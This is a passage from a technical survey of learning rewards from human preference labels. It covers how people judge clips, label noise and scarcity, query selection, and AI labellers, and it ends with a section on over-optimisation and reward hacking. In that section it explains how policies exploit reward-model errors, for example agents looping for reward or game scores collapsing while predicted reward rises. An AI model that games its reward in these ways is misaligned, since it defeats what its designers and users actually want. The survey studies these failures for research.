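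For single answers from a language model, the two rules are equivalent. The two answers being compared start from the same prompt and both end the exchange, so they have the same best possible return from the start and from the end, and differ only in reward.

### Mistaking regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. In the maze, the labels imply a gap of 4 between the two clips, which the reward model can fit by giving 0 to each step towards the exit and −2 to each step away. The true reward is −1 for both. A policy trained on the learned values will still head straight for the exit, and may learn faster because the reward for each step now depends on whether it is towards the exit.

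The learned reward has no fixed zero point, and shifting it can change what the agent does. If three-quarters of the recorded steps lead away from the exit, normalising the rewards to an average of zero adds 1.5 to each. A step towards the exit then earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5, so the agent gains 1 every time it steps back and forth. In a long episode, it earns more by never leaving the maze. The learned reward can also fail if the maze changes. If someone moved the exit, the true reward of −1 per step would still be correct, but the learned reward would keep leading the agent to the old exit.

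### Asking people to follow the rule

Researchers can try to change how people choose instead of changing the algorithm to suit people, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* does. Knox and colleagues likewise suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the labelling screen can influence which they judge.

Some instructions already push people towards judging by summed reward or by regret. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to consider only events they saw in the clip, and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation. This favours summed reward. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) told labellers comparing maze-running robots to mark down a robot that was heading away from its goal, even if it was nearer the goal than the other robot. This is closer to judging by regret.

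A teacher who exactly followed an instruction to compare summed reward would call the two maze clips equal, so the label would no longer show which way the exit lies. The reward model would then have to learn about the exit from clips that reach it, and an untrained agent produces few of those.

### When some moments count for more than others

People may also give a single dramatic moment more weight than the rest of a clip. Suppose the robot in a 15-step Hopper clip gets a reward of 1 on 14 steps and −5 on the step where it stumbles, for a total of 9. In a second clip of the same length, it shuffles along and gets 0.5 per step, for a total of 7.5. The first clip has the higher total, but a teacher who counts the stumble three times scores it −1 and prefers the second.

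A standard reward model can fit this teacher by setting the penalty for a stumble to 15, although the resulting policy may be too cautious. The model fits less well if the weight a teacher gives a moment depends on the rest of the clip. For example, a teacher who judges each clip only by its worst moment considers three stumbles no worse than one. No fixed penalty per stumble can produce both that tie and a strong preference for a clip with no stumbles.

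Some rules for judging whole clips are consistent with adding up a reward for each step. Christiano and colleagues told contractors that a robot arm spending part of a clip near its target and part far away was worse than one staying at an intermediate distance. A reward of minus the squared distance gives the same order. An arm that spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2 has an average reward of −2, while an arm that stays at distance 1 has an average reward of −1.

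*Preference Transformer* relaxes the assumption in two ways. The reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it in the clip, and each step has a weight that can depend on the whole clip:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S_A − S_B))), where S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, learns the rewards r and the weights w together from the labels. The weights in each clip add up to 1. They only help explain the labels, and the policy trains on the unweighted rewards.

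To test this, the researchers themselves labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of three-second clips for each dataset and trained policies offline with IQL. One comparison method used an LSTM, an older kind of network with a memory, so its rewards could depend on earlier steps, but it gave all steps equal weight. The table shows average scores with human labels and with labels from an error-free scripted teacher. AntMaze is a set of mazes for a four-legged robot. The robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent.

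| Tasks | Labels | Standard reward model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20 | 24 | 49 | 59 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26 | 39 | 50 | 59 |
| Hopper and Walker | Human | 62 | 71 | 84 | 84 |
| Hopper and Walker | Scripted | 80 | 86 | 80 | 84 |
| Robot arm | Human | 73 | 69 | 75 | 79 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77 | 73 | 78 | 79 |

A better account of human choice can explain only part of the large gain on AntMaze, because the method gained almost as much with labels from a scripted teacher that follows the summed-reward rule exactly. Kim, Park and colleagues suggest that a reward computed with access to earlier steps guides the policy better.

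Hopper and Walker provide better evidence about people. When human labels replaced scripted ones, the standard reward model's score fell from 80 to 62, while Preference Transformer's rose slightly. About three-quarters of that fall came from one Hopper dataset, where results varied widely between runs. The comparison with the LSTM suggests that memory alone is not enough, but it does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the LSTM and Preference Transformer also differ in other ways.

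The learned weights give some support to the idea that people count some moments more than others. In the plotted AntMaze clips, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. The human and scripted teachers disagreed about flipping. In one pair of clips, the scripted teacher preferred a robot that ended closer to the goal but on its back, while the human preferred the one still on its feet. The instructions had told labellers to mark down fallen robots, so this disagreement comes partly from the teachers' different criteria rather than from how people weigh moments.

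The benefit of memory is clearer when a task depends on what has already happened. Using a reward model with memory, trained on 300 comparisons, the Hopper robot learned to do a double backflip. A standard reward model failed because the robot's current position and speed do not show how many times it has already flipped.

### Rewarding progress and punishing failure

Teachers who want to help may reward a step in the right direction or punish something that looks bad, even if the task's own reward does neither. Researchers call this *reward shaping*. Ibarz and colleagues found that it often went wrong. Their labellers favoured hitting the ball over scoring points in Pong and Breakout. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive.

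For example, suppose an agent survives only one of every ten attempts to cross a dangerous room. If the reward is 1 for crossing and 0 for dying, an attempt is worth 0.1 on average, and the agent should keep trying. If teachers lower the reward for dying to −0.5, an attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35, and standing still, which has a reward of 0, becomes the better choice. The teachers wanted the agent to cross safely, but at its current level of skill the penalty discourages the practice it needs.

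Label mistakes explain part of the failure in Montezuma's Revenge, and the instructions given to contractors may also have contributed. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that a clip showing a death was "definitely bad", and their guide to Breakout began with hitting the ball. Ibarz's contractors received similar instructions. If the wording was the same, some of these preferences came from the researchers rather than from the contractors' own ideas about how to play.

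Shaping helped in other cases, such as when labelers preferred an upright Ant or gave credit for nearly passing a car in Enduro, though each result comes from a single run. Ibarz's team thought shaping probably also explained why human labels did better than scripted ones in BeamRider.

The regret rule helps to explain the difference. It amounts to adding a bonus for reaching a better position and an equal penalty for losing it. If a driver gets 1 for catching up with a car and loses 1 for falling back, going back and forth adds nothing, so the driver gains only by passing the car. Breakout's labels did not balance in this way. If an agent gets 1 for a hit and loses only 0.5 for dropping the ball, it can gain 0.5 by dropping the ball and taking the easy hit after the restart. To shape a reward safely, teachers must therefore judge setbacks as consistently as progress. They must also know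 what counts as progress, which Ibarz's labellers apparently did not in the games that needed exploration.

### Teachers who want different things

When several people provide labels, most methods fit one reward model to all the labels. Suppose 60 per cent of the people like a robot to walk fast, and their reward for a fast gait is 2 higher than for a steady one. The other 40 per cent are afraid of falls, and their reward for the fast gait is 5 lower. Each group's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

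| | Share of teachers | Reward for fast minus steady | Labels that favour fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 60% | +2 | 88% |
| Group 2 | 40% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Pooled | 100% | −0.8 on average | 53% |

The fast gait gets slightly more of the pooled labels, so a single reward model ranks it first, even though the steady gait has the higher average reward. This happens because the share of labels for a gait cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so a strong objection can add little more to the count than a moderate one. With 100 labels, the pooled result could easily go either way, but with 10,000 it would almost certainly favour the fast gait, and the policy would then use a gait that 40 per cent of people strongly dislike.

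The average in the table can also mislead, because the Bradley-Terry model measures reward relative to the size of a teacher's errors. A gap of 5 may mean that the second group cares more, or only that it labels more carefully.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues address a related problem in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026). They keep one shared reward model but learn a trust value α for each teacher:

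P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (R_A − R_B)))

A teacher who agrees with the shared reward gets a positive α. One who answers at random gets an α near zero and has little influence. A teacher who consistently prefers the worse clip gets a negative α, so each of their labels counts as evidence for the opposite choice. The method requires a record of who gave each label, but the teachers do not have to judge the same pairs.

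The formula gives the same probabilities if the reward and all the trust values change sign, so it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which teachers are right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by starting with equal trust in every teacher and a reward of zero everywhere, so that the majority determines the direction of the first update. In simulations with ten teachers, the method found the right direction about 99 per cent of the time when reliable teachers outnumbered opposed ones, but learned the reward with its sign reversed when opposed teachers were in the majority.

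On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time with three reliable teachers and one who tended to prefer the worse clip. RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never did. All the teachers were programs, and one was exactly the kind that negative trust is designed to handle. RIME looks for individual wrong labels and cannot recognise a teacher who consistently prefers the worse clip.

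Hosseini's team warn that reversing a dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority view. In the walking example, the majority would set the initial direction in favour of the fast gait. An exact fit would then give the majority a trust of 0.4, the minority −1, and the fast gait a lead of 5, turning the minority's strong objections into strong support. Real groups usually agree about many other pairs, such as those in which one robot falls over, and this would help to keep the minority's trust positive. But a single trust value cannot represent someone who agrees about falls and disagrees about speed.

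Other methods fit several reward models. *PrefMoE*, from Yuan's team, combines reward networks in proportions that depend on the behaviour being scored, but the networks do not correspond to particular teachers. *PREC*, the method Kim, Lee and colleagues describe in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), groups the teachers themselves. Its users label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

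1. A network learns a compact description of the robot's behaviour from everyone's recordings, without using the labels.
2. The system assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains that user's labels.
3. It refits each group's reward model to the labels of its members, giving everyone else's labels a small weight so that a small group does not overfit.
4. It repeats the second and third steps, and finally trains one policy for each group.

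A separate policy for each person would suit individual tastes better in principle, but each user may provide too few labels to train one. Someone would also have to check every policy before use. US regulators, for example, treat powered exoskeletons as medical devices that need software validation and clinical evaluation.

The researchers tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 simulated users, who gave 50 or 100 labels each. With error-free labels, sorting users into three or five groups produced higher satisfaction, both on average and among the worst-off 30 per cent, than a single pooled model or 30 separate ones. These advantages largely remained when they added errors to the labels. But even with grouping, the worst-off users' satisfaction on the Ant robot averaged only 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1.

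The simulated users differed only in how they weighted three features, such as stability and energy use, and no real people have tested the method yet. Grouping users also does not determine how one robot should behave when everyone must share it. In the walking example, two reward models would correctly represent the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much each group's wishes should count.

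### What the teacher cannot see

The usual rule also assumes that the teacher can see everything that affects the reward. A teacher cannot see torque, for example. If Christiano and colleagues had kept the torque penalty in the hidden reward, human labels would have contained no direct information about it. The reward model might even have learned to reward large torques, because they often accompany the fast movement that people prefer.

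In Hopper this hardly matters, because the penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step. On a real robot, though, large torques can waste energy and wear out the joints. Kim, Park and colleagues asked their labellers to favour Hopper clips in which the robot used little energy, but a labeller watching a video can only guess at energy use from how the robot moves.

More labels cannot supply the missing information, and an option to answer "can't tell" helps only when teachers realise something is missing. A person who wrongly believes the robot's gripper is holding the object will confidently give the wrong answer every time. Designers can show teachers more of what matters, for example with a second camera or a display of energy use, and can give them more background. Christiano's team asked contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, because short clips often did not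 show what the game was about.

### How much a small mismatch matters

No model of how people choose will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for rewards inferred from demonstrations, where the algorithm assumes a rule for how people act.

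They first proved that, for any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, there could be a person whose behaviour differs from the assumed rule by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. However, the proof relies on an odd kind of person, whose behaviour departs from the rule only at the exact actions in the data.

Their second result excludes such people by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition (strong log-concavity), they proved that

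average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average mismatch in behaviour

where the mismatch is a KL divergence and c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the mismatch therefore halves the largest error that the bound allows.

Experiments supported the second result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident about their control or still learning the task. Small mismatches between the assumed and simulated behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed behaviour from near-perfect play towards how these people played.

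A large mismatch between the assumed rule and how people actually choose can make the learned reward much less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared algorithms that knew what kind of irrational person they were learning from with algorithms that always assumed the standard, noisily rational one. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a better one. An algorithm that assumes they saw both infers that the nearby reward is almost as good.

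It is uncertain how far the reassuring result extends to preference labels. Choice probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model vary smoothly with reward, and a similar bound is plausible if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. But the result requires a condition on the reward's parameters that a neural network with thousands of weights does not generally satisfy. Hong and colleagues also point out that their bound covers the error in the reward and not the performance of a policy trained on it, because in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large difference in behaviour.

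## Learning from few labels

The reward model must learn to score everything the agent does from very little information, even if every label is correct. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or 720 to 1,200 labels an hour. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so the 700 labels used for each robot contain less than 90 bytes of information. The 5,500 labels used for an Atari game contain less than 700 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text.

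### How much one label can teach

A label carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand and the teacher makes no mistakes. If the reward model already predicts the answer with a well-calibrated probability of 88 per cent, the label carries about 0.5 bits on average, and at 99.3 per cent it carries 0.06. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, even the best-chosen question yields only 0.53 bits, so an hour of labelling provides at most 380 to 640 bits. This agrees with the estimate by Ibarz and colleagues that preferences provide "only a few hundred bits per hour per human".

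Many comparisons give the reward model little information. An untrained Hopper falls over in nearly every clip, and a preference for one fall over another reveals little about how to hop. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, found that many of the first pairs in their grid worlds were extremely similar. Such pairs are also tiring to judge. Ties, which are common in games where points are rare, also do little to narrow down the reward model, because one that gives every state the same reward fits them perfectly.

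Pairs with an obvious winner have the weakness described earlier: their labels reveal little about how much better one clip is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when the reward gap x grows slightly, the probability of choosing the better clip rises at the rate

1 / (2 + exp(x) + exp(−x))

which is tiny at large gaps. The number of repeated labels needed to estimate a gap is proportional to the denominator. The last column below gives the number for a standard error of 0.5.

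| Reward gap | Better clip chosen | 2 + exp(x) + exp(−x) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |

In Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, the number of labels required grows with the square of this quantity, so raising the largest possible gap from 1 to 5 multiplies the required labels by almost 900. The requirement also grows with the square of the number of features in the reward and with the inverse square of the permitted shortfall from the best policy, so halving that shortfall takes four times as many labels.

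Under the theorem, the number of labels needed does not depend on the number of states and actions. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a label about one state also gives information about every other state with the same features. Hopper's true reward has this form, with only three terms. But a neural network has to learn which features matter, and the theorem does not cover the labels needed for that.

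Zhan and colleagues also show how to avoid very large gaps by having the teacher compare two actions in the same state, judging each by how well things could go afterwards. A single action usually changes the return much less than a whole episode of actions can, so the gaps are smaller and the guarantee requires fewer labels. This method would suit a chess teacher better than a Hopper teacher, who would have to judge which of two sets of torques leads to better hopping.

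### What scarcity does to the reward model

A small set of labels is compatible with many reward functions, and which one training produces depends partly on chance. Verma and Kambhampati studied this in a grid of 49 cells where the hidden reward rose towards one corner. Before any labels arrived, the randomly initialised reward model gave some cells much higher rewards than others. When these initial rewards happened to increase towards the goal, the agent did significantly better than when they increased in other directions.

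To address this, they train the reward model before the first question to give the same reward to every state the agent has visited. This made results more consistent and improved average performance. However, they ran each method only three times, too few to measure consistency well, and tested only two grid worlds. RIME's warm start also replaces the random initial rewards, but with rewards that favour unfamiliar states.

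With few labels, a network can also fit details that no teacher would notice. An and colleagues trained a network to predict preferences directly, then tested it on pairs of almost identical segments, one starting a step later than the other. A person could hardly have told the two apart, but the predicted preferences sometimes varied widely. The team added a penalty that pulls such predictions towards 50 per cent. The penalty needs only unlabelled recordings, so it takes no human time. A reward model that adds up rewards step by step is less prone to this fault, because the sums for two almost completely overlapping segments share nearly all their terms.

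Predicted rewards can also be too similar across states. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* compared learned and true rewards for a Walker robot that had to run or flip. The learned rewards were too low for the best states and too high for the worst. Policies chosen with these rewards earned substantially less reward than policies chosen with the true ones.

One likely cause is poor credit assignment. With too few comparisons to separate the good moments in a clip from the bad, the reward model would predict rewards close to the average for both. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant would not fix this, because it would enlarge the random errors as much as the real differences. The paper proposes a method without a reward model, and its plots cover only two tasks with one robot, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

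### Producing behaviour worth comparing

PEBBLE's initial exploration, in which the robot earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, deals with the monotony of early clips. The artificial reward comes from the *entropy* of the states the robot visits,

entropy = −(average of ln p(s))

where p(s) is how often the robot visits state s. The entropy is high when visits are spread widely and evenly. A robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so algorithms estimate the entropy from the distance between each state and its nearest neighbours. A posture unlike any the robot has tried earns a high reward, and another fall onto the same side earns little.

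After pre-training, the first clips show a variety of movements, so the teacher's answers can convey more. Ibarz and colleagues achieved something similar with expert demonstrations, but these require someone who can perform the task, whereas pre-training requires only extra simulation. *B-Pref* does not measure how much pre-training contributes, because Lee and colleagues used it in all the systems they compared.

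The robot can also keep exploring after labelling begins. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RUNE, which trains three reward models and uses

reward = average prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

If the three models predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for a state, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.22. The standard deviation is larger where the models disagree more, so the robot gets a larger bonus for visiting those states, and the visits provide clips for later questions. The bonus's weight, β, shrinks during training, so the robot's reward depends increasingly on the average prediction.

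The researchers added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested it on robot-arm tasks with an error-free scripted teacher. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 94% | 99% |
| Opening a drawer | 10,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 80% | 100% |
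| Unlocking a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Unlocking a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |
| Opening a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |

RUNE never did worse than PEBBLE, but some of its gains depend on very few runs. PEBBLE's 80 per cent success rate on the sweeping task with 10,000 labels has a standard deviation of 40 points, as one complete failure and four complete successes would produce. Halving the number of labels made little difference to either method in most rows, so a shortage of labels was probably not the main obstacle at these label counts.

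### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A system has far more clips than the teacher can judge, so it can try to pick the most informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Each of their three reward models predicted the teacher's answer for every candidate, and the teacher judged the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models predict a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance that the teacher prefers clip A, the answer will show that at least one model is badly wrong.

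A simpler rule needs only one reward model and selects pairs with a predicted probability close to 50 per cent. It does not distinguish pairs where the model has not learned which option is better from pairs where the options are equally good. If three models all predict 50 per cent, the options may be equally good, and the disagreement rule would not select that pair.

Evidence on whether such selection helps is mixed. Christiano's team found that it performed worse than random choice on some tasks, and Ibarz's team found no improvement in Atari games. Lee and colleagues found that both rules clearly outperformed random choice when they trained the four-legged Quadruped with PEBBLE. They also tested a rule that spreads the questions over as many different kinds of pair as possible, but it did no better than random choice and took longer to compute.

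In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the teacher could call two clips equal, and the two successful rules for choosing questions produced more ties than random choice did. The robots still learned more from these labels, perhaps because a tie corrects a reward model that wrongly scores one clip above the other. The share of questions that get a clear preference is therefore a poor measure of how useful a set of questions is.

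The three studies used different tasks, training algorithms and label budgets, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Three networks trained on much the same labels may also make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Pairs with a predicted probability near 50 per cent are often close calls, on which human teachers make more mistakes. Experiments with a scripted teacher that makes no errors do not show this problem.

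The timing of the questions seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of questions the same and compared asking them at a constant rate with asking them at a rate that fell or rose during training. On most tasks, neither a falling nor a rising rate did much better than a constant one.

With language models, the system can generate new answers for comparison. The usual approach samples both answers from the current model, so they are often similar. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposed making the two answers differ more. For some prompts, its method samples both answers as usual. For the rest, it takes one answer from a version of the model that exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other from a version that partly undoes them.

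In the theoretical version of the method, the weights on an answer are

exaggerated weight = current probability × (current probability / starting probability)^β

reduced weight = current probability × (starting probability / current probability)^β

With β = 0.1, if training has made an answer a thousand times more likely, the first version doubles its weight and the second halves it, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The teacher's verdict then tests whether training has been moving in the right direction. Feng and colleagues proved that fitting the preferences on these pairs changes the model in nearly the same direction as increasing the true reward would.

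In experiments with an eight-billion-parameter language model, the method reportedly reduced labelling and computing costs by more than 40 per cent when new labels arrived after each round of training. Another AI model supplied all the labels, and the language model learned from them without a separate reward model. The saving might differ with human labels or with the two-step pipeline.

### Self-labelling and limits on confidence

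SURF (Park et al., 2022) uses its reward model to label additional pairs of clips, but only when the model's predictions are confident. It also cuts shorter clips from the labelled pairs and gives them the original preference label.

Self-labelling adds no new information about what the teacher wants. If the reward model gives one clip a 99 per cent chance of winning and then trains on that prediction as if it were certain, the gradient on each clip's total reward has a size of only 0.01. Self-labelling mainly strengthens the model's existing predictions, including the wrong ones that probably hurt SURF under structured noise. Shortened clips can also mislead the model, because shortening may cut out the moment that decided the label, such as a stumble.

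SURF also did worse than plain PEBBLE in a recent comparison that used an error-free teacher. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested both on six robot tasks with 100 to 4,000 labels. On average, PEBBLE reached 53 per cent of the performance of ordinary training on the true reward, and SURF reached 43 per cent. The comparison is not neutral, because the researchers were testing both against their own method, but they used publicly available code for both.

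Their own method, STAR, uses label smoothing, which Lee and colleagues had found ineffective against wrong labels, to stop the reward model from becoming overconfident about a small number of correct ones. With a softened label of (1 − ε, ε), the loss no longer keeps falling as the predicted gap widens, but is lowest at a finite gap,

gap = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1.

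The disadvantage is that training pushes the reward gap for every clear preference towards the same target, 4.6, whether the preferred clip is slightly better or far better. Too much smoothing therefore distorts the sizes of the rewards. Bai and colleagues found that even ε = 0.01 helped noticeably. Tasks with few labels did best with more smoothing, and tasks with thousands did best with less, as expected if the main benefit is to prevent overfitting.

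STAR's other component changes how the policy learns, to avoid overestimating untried actions. It trains an additional, more cautious critic using only actions in the replay buffer, and penalises the policy for moving far from the actions this critic favours. On the running robot Cheetah, STAR overestimated returns by 7 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for SURF.

Removing the components separately shows what each contributes. Cheetah's column gives returns and the others give success rates.

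| Version | Cheetah | Opening a window | Sweeping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 492 | 10% | 42% |
| Smoothed labels only | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Cautious critic only | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| Both | 714 | 65% | 81% |

The cautious critic helped more than the smoothed labels in all three tasks. Part of the damage from scarce labels therefore seems to occur when the policy learns from an imperfect reward model, and changes to this step can reduce that damage.

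STAR also did well with labels from real people. Bai and colleagues reused the human comparisons that Kim, Park and colleagues had collected for *Preference Transformer*. On the AntMaze tasks, STAR averaged 59, the same as IQL with the true reward, while Preference Transformer averaged 49. Another recent method, DTR, averaged 56. Results on individual mazes varied by 10 to 17 points, so STAR's lead over DTR is uncertain. On four tasks with a robot arm, a method without a reward model did slightly better than STAR.

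In a separate demonstration, people taught STAR's robots four new skills, including a Hopper backflip and a prowling walk for Cheetah, using 50 comparisons per skill. The evidence is a set of videos, as it was for PEBBLE's backflip, but it suggests that a person can specify a simple movement in a few minutes of labelling.

### Ranked lists and AI teachers

A teacher can also rank several clips or answers at once. Ranking four items gives six pairwise labels, but four items have only 24 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 4.6 bits, rather than the six bits that six independent labels could carry. Ranking mostly saves viewing time. Sorting four items through separate comparisons could take five questions and ten viewings, whereas a teacher ranking them together looks at each item perhaps once or twice.

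One mistake in a ranking can also make several of the implied labels wrong. If the teacher puts the best of four items last, three of the six labels are wrong. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI researchers asked people to rank four to nine answers per prompt. The reward model overfitted when the researchers mixed the resulting pairs into the dataset as if they were separate judgements, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together during training instead.

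Using an AI model to label pairs almost entirely removes the limit on human time. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label 300,000 pairs of chatbot answers. A person would need more than 330 hours to label that many pairs at four seconds each, the pace for short robot clips, and reading two long answers takes far longer than four seconds.

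However, more AI labels bring the reward model closer to the AI teacher's judgement, including any systematic errors, and not necessarily closer to what people want. The experiments by Aouad's and Feng's teams avoid this problem by treating the AI teacher's scores as the true reward, so they measure how efficiently a method learns from labels but not whether people would like the result. Checking that still requires human judgements, though probably fewer than training would.

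### What additional comparisons buy

To test how performance grows with the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, giving 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

They tested each reward model with *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. They used 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and scored the chosen answers with the 70-billion-parameter model. The gain is the average improvement over a randomly chosen answer, measured in standard deviations of the true score. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gain at any N.

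With M comparisons, the results closely followed

highest gain = a + b × √(ln M)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0 per cent, one based on √M explained 80 per cent, and a straight line explained 57 per cent. The evidence is therefore strong that returns diminish steeply, but weak on whether the square root belongs in the formula. A statistical test could not separate the two best curves for the smallest reward model, although it favoured the square root for the larger ones when the labels had no errors.

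On the fitted curve, 41 per cent of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by 6,000, and another 36 per cent by 60,000. The last 240,000 comparisons add only 23 per cent. The pattern was similar when the teacher chose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of the labels.

The researchers explain the pattern by comparing it to picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of n answers is on average at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. That is 3.0 for 100 answers and 4.3 for 10,000, so a hundred times as many candidates adds only 1.3. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, which leads to the limit

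gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and K is the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Extra labels are of no use to a policy that has to stay very close to the starting model, and freedom to move further is of no use without enough labels to guide it. The researchers conclude that K should grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If pM rises from a thousand to a million, the suitable K only about doubles.

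In this theory, the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about any other answer. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, and they were tested only on answers they had not seen before. The close fit therefore supports the shape of the curve more than the theory's explanation for it.

The team added comparisons by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Someone collecting 600 labels would normally spread them over many more prompts, and might do much better than the curve suggests. Finding the best N also requires the true scores, which a real user does not have.

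In Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, by contrast, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. Their result measures how close a policy gets to a fixed best performance, as when a robot learns to walk, while Aouad and colleagues' result measures how far above average a chosen answer can be when there is almost always a slightly better one to find.

Extra labels do not always help. In the Atari game Hero, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents without demonstrations did not improve as the number of labels rose from about 1,100 to 6,800, probably because random exploration produced little behavior worth comparing.

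## How a policy exploits the reward model's errors

A policy can turn out very bad even if the reward model it was trained on is nearly right on average. Reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, and the highest predictions tend to be overestimates. Past some point, further training can raise the predicted reward while true performance falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. *Reward hacking* means exploiting loopholes in any reward, learned or written by hand, as when the robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt.

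### Why the highest predictions are too high

Suppose the predicted reward for a behaviour is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error averages zero across all behaviours, but it tends to be positive among those with high predictions. Because the true value and the error vary equally, each contributes half of the prediction on average, so behaviours predicted at 2.0 have an average true value of only 1.0.

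Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With both averages at zero, it is

expected true value = predicted value × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value for a prediction of 2.0 is 0.5. If the error has only a tenth of the variance, it is 1.8.

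If true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, the highest prediction among 100 random candidates averages about 3.5, and that candidate's true reward averages about 1.8. Among 10,000 candidates, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. Under these assumptions, searching more candidates widens the gap between predicted and true reward from 1.8 to 2.7, but still improves the behaviour. True reward can fall only if the errors include rare extreme values or depend on the behaviour, for example by growing as the policy moves away from the clips that people labelled.

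### Leaving the labelled states

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. According to the team, the agent's behaviour changed after the labelling ended, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so early clips probably contain far more evidence about losing points than about winning them.

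For each of their nine games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was trained alongside them, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the plotted runs of these three games, the predicted reward rose steeply while the game score collapsed.

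Each frozen reward model had just guided an agent to its best result, so it was adequate by ordinary standards. However, its labels covered the situations the first agent had reached. A new agent explores differently, and once it finds behaviour the model overrates, no new labels correct the mistake.

Ibarz's team found no persistent exploitation when labelling continued. Scores sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. A teacher can mark down a loophole once it appears regularly in the clips.

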